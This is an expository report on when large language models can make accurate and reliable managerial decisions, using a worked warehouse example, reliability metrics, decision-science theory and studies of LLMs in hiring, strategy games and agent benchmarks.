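# Conditions for accurate and reliable managerial decisions by large language models

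## What it means for a language model to manage accurately and reliably

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, including instructions to other software. Companies first used these programs to draft letters, answer customers and write code. Some have begun to let them make managerial decisions, which commit an organization's people, money or stock. Such decisions include how many boxes to reorder, who works on Saturday, which applicants get an interview and whether an employee receives a written warning. Some firms list AI agents on the organization chart, and one shop, Andon Market, has an AI manager.

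How far managers rely on AI for decisions about their staff is hard to establish. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) reports a survey by the career website Resume Builder in which about 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports. Of those managers, 78% used it for raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for terminations, so roughly 38% of all managers surveyed had used AI in a decision to fire someone. Only about 32% of the managers using AI for these decisions had formal training in doing so ethically. "Relying on AI" could mean anything from asking for help with the wording of a letter to following a verdict, so the survey shows little more than that the practice is common.

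Whether companies should let language models make managerial decisions depends largely on two properties, accuracy and reliability. A model can have one without the other, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech.

### One decision from start to finish

An LLM's behaviour comes from training rather than from a list of rules written by its developers. As the model processes text and makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the "weights") to reduce those mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The trained model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each one by chance from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the output still changes occasionally when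 the chance element is set to zero, because of rounding differences and the way the computers group incoming requests.

On its own, an LLM can only write text. It becomes an agent when it uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a database search, an email program or an ordering system. The software developer Willison (2025) reports a short definition he heard at a conference held by the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the LLM carries out some of them, whereas in an agent the LLM chooses the next step itself.

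In an invented warehouse with thirty staff, a packer named Dana writes on Tuesday that she would like Friday off. Software combines her message with standing instructions ("at least six packers on every shift, answer within a day") and records such as Friday's rota into one long text, which the model reads. Facts about the warehouse that are missing from this text can't affect the decision unless the model fetches them with a tool, so it looks up Dana's leave balance, and the result is added to the text. The model reads everything again and writes its decision to approve the request and move a colleague from the late shift to cover for her. The scheduling tool changes the rota and notifies both people. Dana gets Friday off, and the colleague may lose time with his children. If packing then runs late, the model will have that information only if a person or a program records it.

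*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a similar chain of steps for a hypothetical personnel agent. A manager tells the agent to invite a candidate to the next round. The agent finds the candidate's address in a database, has a second agent send congratulations and ask for three time slots, books the interviews and updates the candidate's status. None of these steps is difficult, but a congratulatory email to the wrong candidate is hard to take back.

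An error can enter at any point in the chain. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a decision. If each step goes right 99% of the time and one slip spoils the result, a five-step decision comes out right about 95% of the time (0.99^5) and a ten-step decision about 90%. Anthropic lists this compounding of errors as a drawback of letting agents run by themselves. One experiment is consistent with the warning, though it does not prove that compounding was the cause. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 20 simulated workflows with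 human and AI workers. An agent that assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone reached more of the goals (about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one that reasoned step by step about what to do next. In workflows with many tasks, such as an airline launch, the gap was 0.37.

The mistake may be in the instructions themselves. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) contains a test case in which the model plays the recruitment system of a fictional cloud company. The statutory minimum wage is 2,320 yuan a month. The draft plan pays new night-shift moderators 2,180 yuan during probation, plus a night allowance of 250 and a bonus of up to 400. The model is asked to recommend pay and comment on efficiency, competitiveness and cash flow, but not on legality. The base pay is 140 yuan below the minimum, and the allowance makes up the difference only if employers may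 legally count it. A model could answer every question in the assignment sensibly and still recommend an illegal wage.

### Classes of decision and levels of authority

Management researchers usually sort decisions by time horizon, as *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) does. Operational decisions, such as staff assignment and short-term ordering, are made daily and rely mostly on internal numbers. Tactical decisions, such as inventory targets and safety stock, cover a few months to about two years. Strategic decisions, such as a merger or entry into a new market, commit the whole organization for longer and rely heavily on outside information.

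Classifying managerial decisions by what they affect is more useful for studying errors than classifying them by time horizon, because it shows who bears the consequences of a mistake. Stock and pricing decisions include reorders, discounts and the choice between suppliers. Scheduling decisions include leave and the assignment of tasks. Hiring runs from the first sorting of applications to the offer. Appraisal and discipline include ratings, raises, promotions, warnings and dismissals. Strategy covers large, rare commitments. Time horizon still matters within a class. For example, a stock decision can be operational (today's reorder) or tactical (how much spare stock to hold).

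*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) had five leading models reallocate a company's resources on conflicting advice from four simulated advisers. Nearly all the plans respected the constraints, but they differed in how well they suited the situation, and models that engaged more deeply with the conflicting views tended to choose more timid actions. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) ran 11 models through a long simulation of a finance chief's job. The company survived in only 16% of the models' trials, while the human experts kept it alive every time and scored $152.2 million, nearly double the best model's score. The human baseline is tiny and developers have released stronger models since, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The broader finding, that a company can fail even when its plan respects the constraints, is more likely to last.

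Each class can have a different level of authority. At the lowest level, the model advises and a person decides. At the next, the model prepares the whole decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. At the highest, the model acts alone and a person reviews the decision later. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the demands on an agent should rise with its autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

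A model that only advises can have more authority than its formal role suggests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLMs in hiring, notes that a screening system influences which applications get attention and how recruiters first see a candidate, even where recruiters keep the formal decision. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications the model ranks highest, the other 280 people lose their chance without a human reading their applications.

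### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and calibration

Accuracy is the share of decisions that meet a stated standard. For stock orders, the standard might be that the goods arrive before the shelf is empty and that the order brings in no more than four weeks' supply. If 98 of 100 orders meet it, accuracy is 98%.

Managerial decisions can be judged accurate only against a standard, and for many decisions someone has to choose that standard. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people and 21 LLMs played managers who assigned projects to a human or to an AI system, knowing how accurate each worker would probably be and how much the human would enjoy the work. A manager can weigh accuracy alone, enjoyment alone or both equally. The same assignment can be right under one of these policies and wrong under another, so the employer has to choose a policy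 before anyone can count the manager's errors.

Consistency means making the same decision when the same case comes up again. A manager who refuses every request for a Friday off, although the company's rules allow Fridays, is consistent but wrong each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging the result over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 whether all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed.

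Robustness means giving the same decision when only irrelevant features of the case change. If two leave requests state identical facts, but one is carefully written and the other is full of spelling mistakes, a manager who grants the first and refuses the second lacks robustness. He may still be consistent, if he would give the same two answers every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, but this ratio can be perfect even when many decisions change. If a model gets 10 of 100 leave requests wrong in the original wording and a different 10 wrong after rewording, the ratio is 1, yet 20 employees have received a different answer because of the wording.

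Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often decisions prove right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of 50 orders, about 45 should turn out right. A mediocre decision-maker can be well calibrated if its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Calibration alone is not enough to show a company which decisions to review. A model that is right 98% of the time and assigns 98% confidence to every decision is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 2% that are wrong. Researchers call the ability to distinguish right decisions from wrong ones discrimination, and they measure it separately.

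A model manages reliably if it stays accurate over many decisions, over time and in varied conditions, and keeps costly errors within a stated limit. Suppose a model orders a store's stock with 99% accuracy for ten months. Suppliers then start taking longer to deliver, but the model keeps using the old delivery times, and its accuracy falls to 75% for the last two months of the year. Its average for the year is still 95%, even though the store ran out of stock at Christmas.

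Rabanser and colleagues define reliability a little differently. They exclude accuracy, so a weak system can count as reliable within its limits, and they add the severity of failures as a separate dimension. Their evidence is relevant under either definition. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research-assistant problems and 26 airline customer-service cases in which the agent could change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but reliability rose only a little. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and many were still sensitive to how the instructions were worded. Calibration clearly improved, while discrimination improved on the airline cases but not on the research problems. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common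 violation in the airline cases.

Twenty-six airline cases are limited evidence for conclusions about managers, and using an LLM to judge the violations adds errors. Still, refunds and booking changes are closer to a manager's work than most benchmark tasks, and the gap between what a model can do and what it does consistently appeared across all three companies.

### Bias and noise

The literature on the difference between consistent errors in one direction and scattered errors is older than LLMs. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. One team is biased because its shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, another is noisy because its shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye, and a third is both biased and noisy.

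For judgments that are numbers, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the error of a judgment is the difference between it and the right answer, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, or how far they typically lie from their average. Each error equals the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring this sum and averaging over all judgments removes the cross term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the bias squared plus the noise squared.

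Suppose a warehouse needs 100 boxes of tape. A model that orders 120 every time has a bias of 20, no noise and a mean squared error of 400. A model that orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half has no bias, a noise of 20 and the same mean squared error. A third model, which alternates between 96 and 128, has a bias of 12 and a noise of 16, so its mean squared error is also 144 + 256 = 400. The three are equally bad by this measure, but subtracting 20 from every order would correct the first model, while no fixed correction would help the second.

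Squaring the error penalizes an order of 20 too many as much as one of 20 too few, though the two are seldom equally bad for a business that loses customers when it runs out of stock. The formula also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give a warning, where one counts errors instead.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman described an insurance company whose underwriters judged identical cases. Executives expected the judgments to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Kahneman and colleagues add that ratings of the same employee depend more on who does the rating than on the employee's performance. So the human managers a model might replace do not set a high standard of consistency, and a fair comparison has to include how much their judgments vary.

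Most of that scatter comes from differences between people. A company that gives the work of ten managers to one model removes the differences between the ten, but any bias in the model then affects every decision they used to share. The remaining noise is the variation between the model's own answers to the same case. This is easy to measure because, as Kahneman and colleagues stress, measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer. An employer can give a model the same fifty appraisals five times each and count how often the rating changes, though this count doesn't measure bias.

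### The warehouse in numbers

The model in the invented warehouse makes 200 decisions a week: 150 stock orders, 48 leave and shift decisions, and 2 written warnings. Two warnings a week is a lot for thirty people, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the model acts alone on all 200 and is 98% accurate in each class.

A model that makes 200 decisions a week with 98% accuracy makes an average of 4 errors a week. If the errors are independent, its chance of a week without any is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, which is roughly one such week a year. To have a 95% chance of an error-free week, it would need an accuracy of about 99.974% per decision (p^200 = 0.95), or one error in some 3,900 decisions. Improving from 98% to 99.974% means cutting errors by a factor of 78.

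Errors are rarely independent when a single model works from a single set of records. For example, a wrong delivery time in the supplier file will spoil every order to that supplier. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in this way unless there is evidence of independence, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Dependence between errors can change the chance of a faultless week without changing the average number of errors. If the errors all come in bursts of 20, one week in five, accuracy is still 98% and the average is still 4 errors a week, but 80% of weeks are faultless. With the same accuracy, exactly 4 errors every week would leave no faultless weeks, while one wholly wrong week in fifty would leave 98% of weeks faultless.

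Bursts of mistakes can be better or worse than scattered ones, depending on the harm they cause. Four mistakes scattered among 150 orders are a nuisance, but twenty in one week can stop the packing line. However, a burst is easier to notice.

So far, all errors have counted equally. Suppose a wrong order costs $100 to correct, a wrong leave or shift decision $300, and a wrongful warning $10,000 in legal costs, lost work and perhaps a resignation.

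| Class of decision | Decisions a week | Expected errors at 98% | Cost of one error | Expected weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | 150 | 3 | $100 | $300 |
| Leave and shifts | 48 | 0.96 | $300 | $288 |
| Written warnings | 2 | 0.04 | $10,000 | $400 |
| All | 200 | 4 | | $988 |

The warnings are 1% of the decisions but cause about 40% of the expected loss. Halving the error rate on the two warnings would save $200 a week, compared with $150 for halving it on all 150 orders. The expected loss follows Pan and colleagues' formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a failure by its average severity. That gives 0.02 × $247, or $4.94 per decision, and $988 for 200 decisions.

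The $988 average combines two very different kinds of week. In about 96% of weeks, both warnings are sound and the loss averages $588. In the other 4%, at least one is wrongful and the loss is above $10,000. Over a year with 104 warnings, the chance of at least one wrongful warning is about 88%. Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, and they treat severity as a separate hard limit.

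### The four parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs three things: a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the conditions under which the system is meant to work) and documented evidence. For managerial decisions, it helps to define failure by setting an error limit for each class of decision, because the consequences of failure vary so much between classes. A reliability claim then names the class of decision, the working conditions, the error limit and the evidence.

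"The model is 98% accurate" leaves out the class of decision, the conditions, and any limit on errors. Without the class of decision, the figure puts almost no bound on the damage. Four errors in a week cost $400 if they are all on orders, but $20,600 if they are on both warnings and two leave decisions. Without the conditions, nobody can tell whether the 98% includes the Christmas rush or requests from staff whose first language is not English. The figure also sets no limit on errors in a given week, because it is an average over past cases, which can include very bad weeks.

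The sentence leaves out how many cases the evidence covers, who chose them and who decided what counted as correct. These details matter more for LLMs than for most software because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

For the warehouse, a claim with all four parts might read: "For reorders of the 400 regular products, with the present suppliers and outside December, at most 2% of the model's orders will miss the standard and none will exceed $2,000. In a seven-week shadow test, where the model decided live cases but its decisions had no effect, the head buyer judged 11 of 1,050 orders wrong and found none above $2,000." The claim does not cover leave or warnings. Readers can see what to challenge, such as whether the head buyer shares some of the model's habits.

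A complete claim should also give the share of cases that the model escalated, meaning that it passed them to a human instead of deciding. Pan and colleagues rightly count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and escalates the case, but a model that escalated every case would make no errors and still be useless.

Pan and colleagues want the affected parts of a system tested again whenever the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow changes, since results from the old configuration may no longer apply. If the warehouse switches to a newer model in May, its seven weeks of orders are evidence about the old system, even if the newer model scores higher on every public test.

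## Which managerial tasks allow accurate decisions

A claim that LLMs make reliable decisions has to specify the type of decision, because such claims are much easier to support for some types than for others. Management scholars were classifying decisions by how well a fixed procedure can handle them long before LLMs existed. In *The new science of management decision*, Simon (1960) distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organization has worked out a definite procedure for it, as with Simon's example of reordering office supplies. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, important and without a settled method. Simon treated the two as ends of a continuum, and most managerial work lies between them.

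A textbook from eCampusOntario illustrates a programmed decision with a restaurant that gives a free dessert to every customer who makes a valid complaint. Someone still has to decide whether each complaint is valid, and many programmed decisions contain a small judgment of this kind. Older software could not make that judgment because it needed a yes or no as input. An LLM can read the complaint and decide whether it is valid, which is much of its appeal for routine management, but a company that delegates the rule to an LLM also delegates this judgment.

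Simon's distinction also leaves open whether a manager without a procedure can decide well.

### When a judgment deserves trust

Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and intensive-care nurses whose quick judgments were often excellent. The two set out to find where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they gave a shared account of when an expert's intuition is worth trusting.

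They start from the premise that intuitive skill is a form of recognition. For example, a fire commander notices something about a burning house that reminds him of what happened in similar fires, and he orders his crew out before he can explain why.

Kahneman and Klein hold that recognition works only in a predictable environment, where cues that a person can identify have stable links to later outcomes. For example, an experienced nurse can spot signs that a premature baby is developing an infection before the blood test comes back. There are no such signs, or none that last, for the price of a single share next year. A predictable environment can still involve chance. Poker players lose many hands through bad luck, but the odds are stable, so skilled players do better over time.

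The expert must also have had a chance to learn the links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An anesthetist sees within minutes whether the dose was right, whereas a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

Finally, confidence is not evidence of skill. People feel sure of a judgment when the story behind it is coherent, whether or not they have had the chance to learn to make such judgments well. Kahneman and Klein conclude that one should assess the environment and the expert's learning history, and give little weight to how sure the expert sounds. They add that people are often skilled at some parts of their job but not others. A personnel manager who is very good at calming quarrels may have no skill in predicting which applicants will stay for a year.

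### Does the argument apply to a model that learned from text?

LLMs need a predictable environment as much as human experts do, because predictability depends on the environment rather than on who is deciding. If nothing known today predicts whether customers in a new country will buy a product, a model can't predict it either. Software may pick up weak cues that people miss and apply them more consistently, and Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that simple formulas often beat experts where cues are weak. These advantages bring accuracy closer to the limit set by the cues but can't raise that limit.

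The learning requirement is harder to transfer. An LLM first learns to predict the next word of existing text, so its feedback is about wording, not about whether an order arrived before the shelf was empty. The text is also a skewed record of management, because companies write up their successes, consultants write about what they sell, and almost nobody writes down the thousands of routine reorders from which a buyer learns. A model's weights also normally stay fixed after release, so after a tape shortage in March it won't order earlier in April, as a human buyer would, unless someone records the shortage.

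The best reply is that it shouldn't matter how a decision-maker learned a regularity. A stock-control manual records what other people learned from running out of stock, and human buyers read manuals too. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where the feedback does concern results. Within a session, a model can learn from outcomes that the software reports to it.

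Each side is right about different regularities. Many texts mention the rise in demand for packing tape before Christmas, but no text a developer could have collected mentions that one supplier delivers late whenever its only driver is on holiday. Feedback on this particular class of decision is still necessary, but it can come from the training, the records the model reads, or a test that compares its decisions with the results. A test can make up for missing experience because an employer can measure a model's skill without knowing how the model acquired it. Testing is easier with a model than with a person, since an employer can put a thousand past orders to a model in an afternoon.

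### Five features of a suitable task

To allow accurate decisions, a task needs a stated goal, cues that predict the result, and quick feedback. Without a stated goal, no one can tell which result the cues should predict. Quick feedback lets the decision-maker learn and lets the employer count errors while there is still time to act on them. For a model with fixed weights, counting errors is often the more important use of feedback.

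The task should also have few dependent steps, since errors compound. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, one false belief about a delivery can derail weeks of later decisions. Finally, the decision should be reversible. This limits the damage from an error and lets a company learn by trial, though it doesn't make the decision more accurate. For example, a buyer who is unsure about a new product can order twenty boxes and see how well they sell.

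In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) list what makes strategic decisions unusually hard: the parts depend on one another, the stakes are high, the commitments are partly irreversible, feedback is late and noisy, and there are no clear precedents. Tasks suited to large language models are close to the opposite on every point. Four kinds of decision compare as follows.

| Feature | Stock orders | Leave requests | Hiring | Market entry |
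|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Clear: no empty shelf, no more than four weeks' supply | Mostly clear: enough staff, fair treatment | Partial: someone must define a good packer | Disputed: profit, growth and survival pull apart |
| Cues that predict the result | Strong for regular products | Strong: rota and leave balance settle most cases | Moderate to weak | Weak |
| Quick feedback | Days or weeks | Days for staffing, months for resentment | Months, and only for people hired | Years, mixed with other causes |
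| Few dependent steps | Yes | Yes, unless one change sets off others | No: each stage filters the next | No |
| Reversibility | High: sell the surplus later | High until the day itself | Low after an offer, and few firms revisit a rejection | Low |

The ratings are judgments about typical cases. A first order for a product that the warehouse has never sold looks like any other stock order but has weak cues. Suppose 140 of the 150 weekly orders are reorders and 10 are first orders, and the model gets 1 reorder and 2 first orders wrong. It is still 98% accurate on stock orders overall, but it is 99.3% accurate on reorders and 80% accurate on first orders. A single rating for all stock orders would hide this difference, so it is better to rate narrower classes.

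Hiring gives a company feedback only on the people it hires, a problem the table partly shows. If sixty people apply for three packing jobs and all three hires do well, the company has a perfect record but cannot tell whether ten of the other fifty-seven would have done better. More applicants will not solve this, because the company still gets no feedback on the people the model rejected.

### Games in which every condition holds

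Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three standard psychology tasks to five models and 360 people, with 120 people on each task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs to make it harder for the models to rely on published accounts of the tasks.

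In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at once but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay less but come out ahead. The player has to discover this from wins and losses. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and four of them came close to the results of two standard algorithms for such problems. The models learned during the game which decks were better, so the result is evidence that a model can acquire a skill from feedback.

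In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. One of ten red or blue boxes hides a coin, and players stake points on the color of that box. People staked about 25% of their points when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1. The models' stakes varied less. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds and got the highest scores, while Gemini usually staked under 30% and did worse than people. In a third task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and Li and colleagues report that models generally did better than people on this task too.

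The high stakes scored well in the game, but a company that did the same with its own cash could ruin itself. If a company with $100,000 makes five bets in a row, staking 90% of its remaining cash each time with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, its average result is about $229,000. The most likely result, three wins and two losses, leaves it with $6,859. Staking 25% each time, with the same wins and losses, leaves about $109,900. Whether a strategy is near-optimal therefore depends on how results are scored, and a business usually cares about survival.

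These tasks have a fixed goal and stable odds, and they give a result after every move. They show what models from 2024 and early 2025 could do when the conditions for learning were in place. Li and colleagues did not test tasks with missing records, conflicting goals or staff who object. All of these models now have stronger successors.

### An AI interviewer in a real hiring process

The best field evidence comes from an experiment by the economists Jabarian and Henkel, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarizes. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications that met a firm's requirements to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications sent directly to a human or the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI received more offers, started work more often and were more often still there after a short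 period than those interviewed by a human.

Per applicant, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, according to Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 working paper. Since starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same proportion, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely as other new hires to stay for 30 days.

In every group, however, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the experiment tested only how well a model asks questions. Asking questions is the more structured part of hiring, because the goal is to collect certain information, the steps are short, and a recruiter can read the result the same day. Thirty days in a job also reveal little about performance. The recruiters' judgment may have limited a weakness of interviews, which can, according to the review, reward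 a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the work. The results therefore may not apply to a firm that lets the AI interviewer make the offers.

### Strategy, where the conditions fail

From February to July 2024, researchers at Cambridge's business school ran a game in which players acted as chief executive of a car company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports 344 participants, whom heise online's *AI as boss* describes as students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each round, players chose among more than 500,000 combinations of decisions and tried to raise the company's market value without a virtual board dismissing them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game, and the researchers compared it with the two best students and the two best managers.

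GPT-4o was ahead on almost every measure, including product design and cost control. Then the game introduced a slump modeled on the Covid-19 pandemic, and the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students. The model had pursued short-term growth and had no reserve. The bank managers made the same mistake and were also dismissed before the students. This result is expected if accurate decisions require a predictable environment. The patterns that had helped GPT-4o in the early rounds stopped holding, and nothing in those rounds pointed to the slump.

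The experiment used a model that is now outdated, and it was small, comparing that one model with four people chosen for their strong performance. A company founded by one of the researchers designed the game, so the rules reflect the company's view of good strategy. Nobody tested whether a different instruction, such as a warning to keep cash in reserve, would have prevented the model's failure.

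In a larger and more recent study, Allen and McDonald ran 34 models through Back Bay Battery, a teaching game in which a manager spends eight years dividing a research budget between an established battery technology, with about 80% of sales, and a new one. The old business starts to decline around the fourth year, and the new one pays off only after years of steady investment. Each year the model received the same reports as a human player and returned 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research spending. The researchers renamed the company and its products because several models could describe the original game and how to win it.

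The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final sales of the new technology. Models improved until early 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the average of 249 MBA students. Stronger models released later, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average because they made good profits from the old business but invested too little in the new one.

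The instruction asked for the year's decisions without naming a goal, so it was arguably reasonable for the newer models to read it as a request to make a profit. To test whether the missing goal explained their results, Allen and McDonald added an instruction to focus on the emerging technology. The newer models improved slightly but still did worse than the lighter ones had under the original wording. O3-mini, previously the best performer, spent so heavily on the new technology that the game dismissed it much earlier than before. Stating a goal was not enough when the model still had to judge how far to pursue it. The comparison with students is rougher than the comparison between models because the students were taking a course on this kind of problem and played unsupervised at home.

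Advice on strategy has a different weakness. In March 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a study by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. The researchers put seven models through 15,000 simulations that forced a choice between two strategies (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists seven such choices, including long term or short term, and standing out or competing on price. The researchers also varied the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the question.

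Nearly all the models favored the same option on most of the choices. They recommended standing out from competitors over competing on low prices, using AI to help workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The models clearly differed only on whether to explore new businesses or exploit existing ones. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced these preferences only modestly. When free to choose, the models often recommended both strategies at once.

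The study had no correct answers to compare the advice with, and nobody tested how companies fared after following it. Giving the same advice every time may even suit most companies. But advice that barely changes with a company's description is little more useful than advice given without one. A possible explanation, consistent with Kahneman and Klein's argument though not proven by the study, is that the models learned from what people write about strategy, and people write more about fashionable ideas than about the results of unfashionable ones.

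Across the two 2026 studies, models favored the long term when asked in the abstract, but the newest models spent their budget on the short term in the battery game. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and tasks were not identical. Still, it is a reason not to infer how a model will manage money from the strategy it recommends.

Even good advice can do harm by making a manager overconfident. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, gave 976 managers a strategic problem and randomly assigned them to work alone, with GPT-4o, or with a purpose-built system of three AI assistants. Both kinds of help raised confidence. GPT-4o modestly improved expert ratings of the managers' reasoning. The purpose-built system improved the ratings only for experienced managers, while highly educated participants became more confident without doing better. The study did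 not test the strategies in a market.

### How the length of a task affects accuracy

The number of dependent steps in a task is hard to count, so researchers often use the task's length as a rough substitute. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 27-minute estimate is the relevant one for a company that needs the model to be right four times in five.

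Even 80% is far below the 98% assumed for the warehouse. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length rises. The odds are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes. A 98% success rate means odds of 49 to 1, which the curve reaches at tasks of roughly 20 seconds. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything METR measured and is not a sound basis for planning a business, but it does show that a long 50% horizon implies little about work that has to be right nearly every time.

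METR's tasks are mostly software work, with clear goals and results that a program can check. They provide little direct evidence about leave requests or hiring. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published at the time, yet it was among the models that did worse than the students in the battery game. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for that model's 50% horizon that ran from under two hours to over twenty. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) revised the figure to 320 minutes on a new set of tasks, and a later correction lowered the values of recent models by up to a fifth. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, and considers measurements above that unreliable because its tasks are not long enough.

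### A clear rule and an unusual reason

Suppose the warehouse dismisses anyone who arrives late six times in three months. Omar, a packer, has been ten minutes late on six Tuesdays because he drives his daughter to dialysis, which her clinic moved to an early slot. He has been staying late to make up the time. Is dismissing him a structured task?

By Simon's test, dismissing Omar under the lateness rule looks like a programmed decision because the situation recurs, the procedure is definite, and a program that reads the time clock could carry it out. But whether his reason for being late should prevent his dismissal is a nonprogrammed question within that decision. The rule only sets a threshold, and its purpose is to have enough packers when the shift begins. Dismissing Omar would leave the shift short of a packer every day instead of for ten minutes on Tuesdays. The word "valid" in the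 restaurant's dessert rule raises the same kind of question.

If one in twenty employees who reach the sixth late arrival has a reason of this kind, a model that applies the rule mechanically is right 95% of the time but wrong about every employee in Omar's position. The average doesn't show these errors. The company won't discover them from later feedback either, because it rarely learns how a dismissed employee would have done. It also can't easily undo a dismissal.

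The company could write exceptions into the rule for illness, a death in the family and the employer's own mistakes. These would settle many cases, and each added exception would make more of the decision programmed. But the list would miss unusual reasons that its author didn't think of. A more promising procedure is for the model to count the late arrivals, ask the employee why they happened, and escalate the case unless the answer is on a short list of ordinary reasons, such as oversleeping.

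This uses the model's ability to read Omar's explanation, which a time clock can't do. But the model might also fail in new ways, by filing his reason under "family commitments" and carrying on, or by being swayed by how well he writes. Employees may learn which explanations win a delay. In a warehouse with thirty people, such dismissals come up a few times a year at most, so a manager can hear every one, and the short list isn't worth the risk. The model can keep the count and ask for the reason, but the dismissal itself is not a structured task, because Omar's clock records look the same as those of someone who overslept six times.

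## Records, memory and knowledge of the workplace

Omar's clock records did not show why he was late, which was the one fact that mattered. Many managerial errors arise this way, with the model reasoning correctly from information that is partly false or missing something important. A stronger model will usually make the same mistake, unless it notices that a record conflicts with something else it knows.

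The quality of the records therefore limits accuracy. Suppose a relevant fact is wrong or missing in 5% of the warehouse's leave and shift decisions, and this makes half of those decisions wrong. The model can then get at most 97.5% of all the decisions right, however well it reasons, which is below the 98% assumed for the warehouse.

### Four ways information can fail

A model can make a bad decision because a record is wrong. For example, a warehouse's stock system might show 40 rolls of tape when the shelf holds 4, because someone typed an extra zero. The model does not reorder, and the packers run out.

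A record can also be incomplete even if every entry in it is correct. Suppose a packer phones to say that his bus has broken down, and the shift leader forgets to enter the reason for his lateness in the attendance system. The model then counts an excused late arrival as unexcused.

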